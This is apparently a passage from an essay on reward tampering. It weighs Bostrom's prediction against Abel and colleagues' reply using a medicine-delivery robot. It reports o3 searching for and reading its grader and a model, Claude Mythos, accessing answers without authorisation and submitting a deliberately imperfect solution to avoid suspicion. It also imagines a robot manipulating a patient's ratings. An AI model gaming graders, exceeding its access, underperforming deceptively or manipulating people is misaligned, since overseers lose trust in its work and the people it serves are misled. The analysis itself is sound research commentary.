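The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more radical objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Abel and colleagues, he argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent that maximises reward in the real world would cheat by altering its own reward signal. It would then have no reason to behave well, or to do anything else its designers wanted.

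Suppose the medicine robot could take 3 moves to reach the computer that stores its scores, then add 1,000 points to its record. A robot that maximises the points it receives would value this plan at −3 + 1,000 = 997, compared with 6 for delivering the medicine by the short route. No punishment for crossing carpets would deter it, since it could delete the punishment too.

Abel and colleagues reply that the objection applies only to a learner that does not know its reward function and tries to observe as many rewards as possible. A robot that knows the function can use it to evaluate plans directly. The function gives no points for changing a number in a computer, so tampering would only lose the robot 3 points for the moves, and it delivers the medicine instead. A plan to replace the function scores no better, because the robot evaluates that plan with its current function.

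This is a good answer for a planner with a fixed, known goal, but moral training by feedback rarely has one. The designer can write down the points for moves and deliveries, whereas the moral reward depends on people's judgements, which the robot has to discover. Abel and colleagues' model allows for this by treating the true moral standard as hidden and feedback as evidence about it. The robot would then gain nothing by forging feedback, provided it understands that a forged score carries no information. Knowing the reward function also does not protect against a badly written one. The robot that knocks down the walking stick to pick it up again exploits such a function without tampering with its reward signal.

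The newer evidence counts against part of the reply. Training a neural network with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but it does not make the reward function the network's goal, so a designer can't simply choose between the two kinds of agent that Abel and colleagues describe. The o3 results suggest that in some settings the strengthened behaviour includes paying attention to the grader. These results don't refute the proposal, because o3 wasn't designed to plan with a known moral reward or to treat feedback as evidence of one, but they do show that ordinary reinforcement learning can't be relied on to produce an agent that does either.

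Bostrom's prediction has partial support. Højmark and colleagues report that at some stages of the o3 run, the model often searched for the grading program and read it. They also describe a case from Anthropic in which a model called Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These models were cheating on particular tasks, which is much less than taking control of the reward itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent in Gray Swan's tests also suggests that cheating need not increase with ability, although the model could have scored well because it recognised the tests.

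A home robot might be able to tamper with its reward even without access to a computer. If its reward comes from a patient's thumbs-up, it can influence the patient by asking for praise at the right moment or by being slow with the next errand after a bad rating. A robot that treated ratings as evidence, as Abel and colleagues propose, would have to learn to give less weight to ratings it had influenced.
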